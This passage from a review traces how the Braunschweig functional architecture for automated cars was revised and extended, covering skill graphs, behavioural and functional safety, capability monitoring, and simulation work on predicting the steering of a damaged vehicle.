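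The project even removed from its specification the one manoeuvre that would have tested that level, pulling into the right-hand traffic lane to pass a stationary obstacle. The engineers had wanted to include it, but their hazard analysis showed dangers they could not control within the project. Allowing the manoeuvre would also have ruled out the simple safety rule that the vehicle must never cross the line into traffic.

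Graubohm and Maurer also acknowledge that the work was not purely top-down. The safety requirements were meant to be as independent of any technical solution as possible, but some earlier decisions about the control units influenced them.

### The authors' own standard

Matthaei and Maurer had said it would count as evidence for the architecture if its basic structure stayed stable across several real vehicles. The 2017 revision kept the three levels, the upside-down U of the signal flow, the separate place for localization sensors, and the division between looking outwards and looking inwards. It also still combines perception-based and localization-based driving. The group left the sensor block unchanged and changed the extraction of features only slightly.

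However, only one of the original four columns was neither merged with another nor renamed, apart from being given a longer title. Communication became a column, the tactical level gained a new intermediate step, and information began to flow upwards. The levels and the main flow of information lasted, but the columns had changed within two years, so whether the "basic structure" survived depends on whether it includes the columns.

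The first reading seems fairer, since most changes added a connection or moved a boundary and none forced the team to start again. This is still modest support, because both projects involved the same institute, whose members could adjust the plan whenever it did not fit. Much of what lasted, such as the three levels and the upside-down U, was also older than the plan. A car built from the published diagram by a team elsewhere would be better evidence.

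### Rival designs and outside criticism

The published comparisons of architectures compare only their diagrams. No one appears to have built similar vehicles on different architectures and measured safety, faults or the work needed to add a function.

The closest rival is the Swedish architecture that Behere and Törngren (2016) describe in *A Functional Reference Architecture for Autonomous Driving*. They group its components under perception, decision and control, and manipulation of the vehicle platform, and recommend a clean split between the "driving intelligence" and the platform, meaning the vehicle that carries out its commands. Ulbrich and colleagues, who discuss an earlier version, find most of its components similar to their own, but they leave energy management to the vehicle itself and place reflexes such as emergency braking in stabilization. Behere and Törngren refined and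 applied their design over five years on prototypes in three categories of vehicle. By Matthaei and Maurer's standard, that is at least as good a record as Braunschweig's, although the refinements raise the same question of how much of the design stayed fixed.

The platform also drew the most direct outside criticism. In *A Taxonomy and Systematic Approach for Automotive System Architectures*, Bach, Otten and Sax (2017) write that neither the 2015 article nor the work of Taş and colleagues covers legacy systems comprehensively. Carmakers have spent decades perfecting functions such as electronic stability control and want to reuse them. Bach and colleagues therefore arrange functions by how far software has processed the information, from physical signals through raw and filtered data to interpretation, and include the engine, battery and air conditioning.

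Their complaint is largely right. Matthaei and Maurer showed where stability control belongs in their grid, but a carmaker would also need to know how the new functions share the brakes with it. The 2017 revision added the horn, lights, wipers and door locks as actuators but did not address the systems that operate them. Bach and colleagues demonstrated their alternative by using it to diagram existing functions, without building a car.

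Taş and colleagues instead emphasize detecting faults and continuing with reduced functions. They surveyed well-known automated cars and found, for instance, that a module in the Korean car A1 checked whether the other modules were still running and started a backup when a critical one failed. This had prevented some accidents. They conclude that a monitor should supervise the whole system. Their survey cannot isolate the effect of monitoring, however, because they chose successful vehicles, and Bertha completed its route with no fallback mechanisms.

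The Braunschweig group partly replied in *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (Bagschik, Nolte and colleagues, 2018). The paper discusses a design by Taş and others in which the block that assesses performance sits across the flow of information, seemingly unconnected to it. The group takes this as a hint that a functional diagram alone cannot express monitoring and reliability. It also says that Bach's design shows only information flow, connections and groups of functions. The same objection applies to the group's own diagram, and the group accepts that one functional view is not enough.

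In *A Standard Driven Software Architecture for Fully Autonomous Vehicles*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) argue that many architectures merely record how a team built its car, so nobody can trace requirements to components. They criticize Behere and Törngren for putting too many functions into one block, but never mention the Braunschweig work. Their complaint about traceability would fit the 2017 revision better than the original, because Matthaei and Maurer started from a list of requirements, while Ulbrich and colleagues justify their changes with examples and definitions and do not link each block to a requirement.

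### Choices left open

Ulbrich and colleagues list several questions they could not settle, including where prediction belongs. Tracking software predicts where an object will be in the next measurement, guidance predicts how a situation will develop, and stabilization predicts movement. They regard prediction as a tool that many modules use, and suggest drawing it as an additional layer in a third dimension, though this would make the diagram harder to read.

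Self-representation, the car's model of its own state and abilities, has a similar problem. Most of it comes from vehicle sensors and so belongs in perception. But if the car strays from its planned path, the monitoring in planning and control detects this first, and the deviation is also evidence of what the car can currently do. The team again considers a separate layer, which would collect all forms of self-monitoring.

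The team also disagreed about whether navigation or guidance should decide to leave a route. If there is a traffic jam far ahead, navigation should change the route. If taking the exit would cause a collision, guidance must drive on and request a new route. In between are cases where the car could take the exit safely enough, but a small detour would be more comfortable or less risky. The team assigns these cases to guidance, "but not without controversy".

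## Adding abilities and safety to the architecture, 2015 to 2026

In 2018, Bagschik and colleagues pointed out that the Braunschweig architecture looks the same whether the car is on an empty motorway or passing parked vans and cyclists in a crowded street. The car has to perceive, locate itself and steer more precisely in the crowded street, but a data-flow diagram can't show how much more precisely.

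They also pointed out that some causes of poor driving are hard to find in such a diagram. A reader can follow the arrows from inaccurate perception to inaccurate planning targets and then to bad steering. A failed steering motor or brake also makes the car drive badly, but that fault is at the end of the flow. The 2017 revision let the controllers report problems upwards, but it did not show which manoeuvres depend on which parts.

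Their remedy was a separate diagram, the skill graph, which shows what each driving task requires. The idea goes back to Munich, where Siedersberger and Pellkofer had developed Maurer's performance measures into a network of capabilities by 2003. Reschka, Maurer and three colleagues presented skill and ability graphs in 2015. Reschka had earlier helped build a system that monitored Leonie's performance and prompted the safety driver to take over when performance fell too low. A driverless vehicle has to use that information itself.

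### The hidden pedestrians

In the 2018 paper's example, an automated car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph (about 40 km/h). A van stands half on the pavement in front of the crossing, and there is oncoming traffic. Two pedestrians are waiting at the crossing, but the van hides them from the car's sensors.

Bagschik and colleagues start from the accident they want to prevent, the death of a pedestrian, and look for ways the car's speed control could cause it. The car might not react to pedestrians, might approach the crossing too fast, or might fail to stop when somebody is there. From these hazards they derive the safety goal that the car must approach the crossing at an "adequate" speed.

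The word is deliberately vague. Weather, distances and people's intentions vary too much for engineers to fix one speed in advance, so they work out what an adequate speed depends on and leave the car to calculate it on the road. The paper discusses three influences:

- the current detection range of the sensors, which bad weather or a fault can shorten;
- the shortest possible stopping distance, which depends on the brakes, the tyres, the load and the road surface;
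- uncertainty about the surroundings, including whether somebody might step out from behind the van.

How an automated car should treat the hidden area depends partly on how much danger people decide it may impose on a pedestrian. The most cautious car would stop at every crossing, whereas a human driver at some point accepts the risk and drives on. An automated car therefore needs an explicit boundary, in distance and speed, beyond which it can only limit the harm by braking to a complete stop. A skill graph can help the car establish how well it can brake, but Bagschik and colleagues note that there is no common definition of the acceptable risk that would fix this boundary.

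### From the safety goal to a check on the road

A skill graph has a driving task at the top and arrows leading down to the capabilities it requires. For example, approaching the crossing requires controlling speed and detecting pedestrians, and controlling speed requires braking. In *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Schubert, Kaufmann and colleagues call it a capability graph and explain that its arrows never form a loop. Engineers draw a set of graphs based on the possible manoeuvres because different manoeuvres need different capabilities.

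They then attach requirements to the capabilities. These requirements become more technical further down the graph, so "adequate speed" near the top may become a minimum deceleration at the braking node. For each requirement, the car has something it can measure while driving, such as the deceleration its brakes can currently achieve. In the 2018 version of the functional architecture, a capability-monitoring component in the guidance block sends the results to the part that chooses the car's behaviour.

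An illustration with assumed figures shows how such a measurement could change a decision. Suppose the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at a constant rate:

stopping distance = speed × 0.5 s + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

From 25 mph (40 km/h), with a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car needs about 13.4 metres to stop. If a fault or a wet road halves the deceleration to 4 m/s², the car would still be going about 28 km/h after 13.4 metres. To stop within that distance, it has to slow to about 31 km/h before the pedestrian appears. The van determines how late the pedestrian comes into view.

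| Distance at which the pedestrian comes into view | Highest speed with braking at 8 m/s² | Highest speed with braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 13.4 m | 40 km/h | 31 km/h |
| 10 m | 33 km/h | 26 km/h |
| 5 m | 21 km/h | 17 km/h |

Drawing the graphs is laborious. In *A Knowledge-based Approach for the Automatic Construction of Skill Graphs*, Jatzkowski, Menzel and colleagues (2021) describe it as manual work for experts with few guidelines, which makes it prone to errors. Mistakes are especially likely when the vehicle's intended operating conditions change and somebody has to update the graphs to match. They propose storing the experts' knowledge in a database and generating the graphs from it.

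Covering all the abilities a vehicle needs on public roads is harder. *How to Drive* (2024), a paper on autonomous, remote and human driving, points out that the published graphs start from specific scenarios and that none shows the full set. The driverless taxi for which Matthaei and Maurer designed the architecture would need a graph that does.

### Behavioural and functional safety

The pedestrian-crossing example concerns behavioural safety, or whether the car drives safely when everything works as designed. Functional safety, the subject of the standard ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by failures in the electrical and electronic systems. A car with perfect brakes and flawless software may be functionally safe and still kill someone by passing the van at 40 km/h.

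The group had encountered this difference in the aFAS project. The project's hazard analysis also covered scenarios in which nothing failed, and in some of them it was unclear what the road workers were responsible for. Somebody could have activated unmanned operation where it was forbidden. Better components would still have left what Bagschik and colleagues call "hazards in high quality software running on fail-safe or fail-operational hardware", so the team redefined what the vehicle was supposed to do.

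Functional and behavioural safety also need different methods. Engineers can express the risk of an electronic failure as a rate, because the failure can happen at any time, whereas a safe speed depends on the scenario. Both methods apply when a component fails. For example, a brake fault is a matter of functional safety, but it also requires the vehicle to drive more slowly at the crossing, which is a matter of behaviour.

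### Linking four views

Bagschik and colleagues place a capability view between the functional view and the software and hardware views. Behavioural safety belongs mainly to the functional and capability views, and functional safety to the software and hardware views. They explicitly link the elements of each view to those of the next. For example, the guidance block might link to the braking capability, which links to the brake-control program, which links to the computer that runs it. An element can have several links, as when many manoeuvres need the brakes.

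An engineer could follow the links down from "approach at an adequate speed" to the parts needed for it, or up from a faulty part to the manoeuvres it affects. In principle, this answers the 2018 criticism of the functional diagram. The example does not include a vehicle test. Bagschik and colleagues left the formal rules for the links, and a trial of them in a full development process, for later work.

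### Self-perception and self-representation

By 2020 the group had used the terms "self-representation" and "self-perception" for years without defining them precisely. In *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020) define self-representation as the "set of explicit internal models of the system's properties". The vehicle can use these models to infer its own state and assess what it is able to do. Self-perception is the process of generating knowledge about that state from data, which may come from internal or outward-facing sensors. For instance, a camera can reveal poor steering by showing that the car is drifting in its lane.

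The models cover the vehicle's shape, motion, capabilities and requirements, such as the timing of its controllers, as well as the linked architecture views. The running car could therefore use the architecture, originally a drawing for engineers, as data to work out what a failed component affects.

Nolte and colleagues reject the definition of self-representation in Reschka's 2017 dissertation, which described it as an image of the system's performance in the current situation. In the group's terms, self-representation belongs to the scene, which does not depend on goals. For example, the deceleration available from the brakes is a fact about the car, but whether it is enough depends on what the car is about to do, so that judgment belongs in situation assessment.

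### Changing the plan as well as stopping

Many designs treat monitoring as a separate layer that switches to a backup when something fails. Martin Törngren and others proposed a design with a normal channel and a supervisor. Nolte and colleagues object that it seems able only to switch between full and reduced operation, which makes it hard to adapt a manoeuvre to a partial fault.

They want information about the car's condition to reach the tactical level. The car starts with all the manoeuvres it was designed to perform. It rules out those that its surroundings make too dangerous and those for which its current capabilities are insufficient, then chooses from what is left. Their example is an intersection with two automated cars, both of which want to go straight on:

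- The blue car cannot detect anything behind it. It should avoid braking hard, because another vehicle may be following closely, and a cyclist beside it rules out an immediate right turn. It can still drive straight on.
- The red car cannot detect anything to its left, where one arm of the intersection lies. Stopping is the only manoeuvre left to it.

A simple "sensor failed" alarm would treat the two cars alike. Ruling out a manoeuvre completely can also be a problem. If a child ran in front of the blue car, braking hard would probably be right despite the risk from behind, so the car would have to weigh one danger against the other.

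Nolte and colleagues would keep the backup. Tactical decisions can take seconds, which is too slow for a critical fault, so a vehicle may need a redundant layer that reacts much faster.

They also consider the opposite design, in which engineers duplicate every sensor, computer and actuator so that no single failure affects the driving. Such a car would have little need to adapt to its own faults. They answer that it would still have to check whether it was within the conditions it was designed for, that full duplication is expensive, and that sensors have physical limits. Road grip supports their argument, because a second set of brakes does not shorten the stopping distance on ice.

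The 2020 paper illustrates its argument but does not test it. A project led by Maurer funded part of the research. The Daimler and Benz Foundation's *value based decision making* page describes plans to try the project's software in an experimental vehicle and in simulation, but gives no results.

### Passengers who need help

Matthaei and Maurer had set aside surveillance of the vehicle's interior. Schräder, Stolte and colleagues (2021) addressed part of that gap in *Compensating the Absence of a Required Accompanying Person*, a conference paper they posted online in 2022. They considered children, frail people and others who now travel with someone who also looks after them.

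Their draft is based on the 2015 architecture and keeps its three levels, but it has two main subsystems instead of four columns. One perceives and represents the vehicle, its surroundings and its passengers, and the other plans and carries out the mission. The actuators now include the doors and a platform that lifts a passenger over the sill. The operational level moves the platform, while the tactical level positions the car and decides when to use the platform. The strategic level rules out stops where the ground is unsuitable and allows extra time for boarding. If the car cannot open its doors safely at the destination, the tactical level reports this to the strategic level, which can then choose another place to stop.

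Whether a backup works also depends on the passenger. An emergency handle helps most people when a door jams, but not someone who cannot operate it. Schräder and colleagues acknowledge that the number of possible disturbances is unlimited. They planned to use the ideas in autoELF, a family vehicle then under construction, so their paper contains a design and examples but no trial with passengers.

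### Architecture views and traceable models

Nolte and Maurer continued the work on linked views in "Architektursichten für Fahrzeugautomatisierungssysteme" ("architecture views for vehicle automation systems"), a chapter for the fourth edition of a German handbook on assisted and automated driving. Nolte's 2025 dissertation is on motion planning based on values and capabilities, both of which the pedestrian crossing example had shown to be necessary for a car.

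Nolte and Maurer (2025), in *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance*, discuss how to keep such links intact throughout development. They compare car-safety standards with ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, a general systems engineering standard that requires documents that make each process traceable. ISO 26262 requires traceability for hardware and software safety requirements, but under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a failure, traceability is only "desirable".

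Nolte and Maurer propose a vocabulary of road-traffic terms for SysML, a standard language for drawing system models. In their example, a pedestrian steps out between parked cars. The model links this scenario to a safety analysis and its requirements, and the pedestrian to the general public, a group with a stake in the car's safety. The paper reuses the group's definitions of scene and scenario but does not cite the 2015 architecture or its 2017 revision, so it continues the work on traceability more than the grid itself. Nolte and Maurer admit that drawing the models can be tedious and that no set of scenarios can cover the open world.

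### Deciding what to measure

The autotech.agil project, which involved around 40 institutions, put some of this to use and developed autoELF and three other prototypes further. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba et al., 2026) describes how specialists in the project agreed on what each vehicle should measure about itself. Maurer is not among the paper's six authors, who come from Braunschweig, Darmstadt and Aachen.

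In the pedestrian crossing example, safety engineers work top-down. They want to know the probability that the car will miss a pedestrian, but the car cannot measure this directly while driving. The perception software's developers may suggest substitutes, such as an estimate of the software's uncertainty, the weather or the time of day. They also work bottom-up from known faults, such as a plastic bag over the lens or an overheated component, and propose ways to detect them.

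The process therefore requires a bottom-up view, which Matthaei and Maurer had warned against using to build a whole vehicle. Schubert and colleagues justify this by arguing that systematic analyses often contain hidden assumptions that a specialist may notice. Adding this view corrects the original position without reversing it, because the safety requirements still come from the top-down view.

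The project partners used the process to specify interfaces for various functions. Schubert and colleagues also report that they had not made the documentation fully traceable, which was the main purpose of linking the views in 2018. They did not set the values at which a measurement should count as a fault, and they found no simple way to include the vehicle's response in the process. The evidence comes from the developers' own experience, with no comparison to a project that worked differently.

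### Predicting how a damaged car will steer

In *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026), Reuter, Schubert and two colleagues, including Maurer, went further with a single capability, that of following a planned path. Their diagram is a simplified version of the one by Ulbrich and colleagues and shows two ways of responding to a fault. The motion controller can compensate by using the remaining actuators differently, or the tactical level can choose another manoeuvre.

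The team simulated MOBILE, a research vehicle that can drive, brake and steer each wheel separately. They combined 222 road segments measured on Braunschweig's ring road with 15 manoeuvres and 10 states of damage, for a total of 33,300 runs. They then trained a neural network to predict a range for how far the car would stray sideways from its path. They used 4,000 runs kept out of the training to adjust the ranges so that about 90 per cent would contain the true value.

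Ranges that are right in 90 per cent of runs on average can be less reliable on some roads. With the ordinary method, the ranges were right in 94.3 per cent of test runs on straighter roads but only 84.8 per cent on more curved ones. After the team adjusted the ranges separately for the two groups, the figures were 90.5 and 90.8 per cent. Roughly one run in ten still fell outside its range, although this is not a problem when the car strays less than predicted.

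In one example, the car has to change lanes at 50 km/h to pass an obstacle, with its steering heavily damaged. The front right wheel can turn to only 15 per cent of its normal angle and the rear right wheel to 8 per cent. For a gentle lane change, the predicted sideways error is at most 0.45 metres, which the lane has room for. For the most abrupt lane change, it is at most 0.87 metres. This is above the cutoff of 0.675 metres, so the software rejects that option. If it rejected every option, the car would stop in its lane.

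Nolte and colleagues had argued for this kind of tactical response, which now has a working predictor and numerical results. But the tests were all in simulation, and Reuter and colleagues write that without further tests, nobody can guarantee that the predictor is valid on real roads. The method also does not assess how well the car perceives moving objects or anticipates what they will do. Reuter and colleagues add that a moving pedestrian, perhaps hidden from view, would change the example drastically, so the method does not cover the crossing from 2018.

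Both 2026 papers also consider end-to-end driving, in which a learned system drives directly from sensor data without separately designed functions. Schubert and colleagues accept that this trend raises the question of whether engineers still need to divide the system so finely. They argue for modules because modules are more transparent, separate teams can develop them, and engineers can update or replace one without changing the rest. Reuter and colleagues argue that both modular and end-to-end cars should provide an interpretable account of their capabilities. Their predictor treats the controller as a black box, so it could in principle work with a learned controller, but they have not tried this. Their set-up relies on a separate tactical layer to act on a warning about the steering, and a pure end-to-end system would need another way to use that warning.
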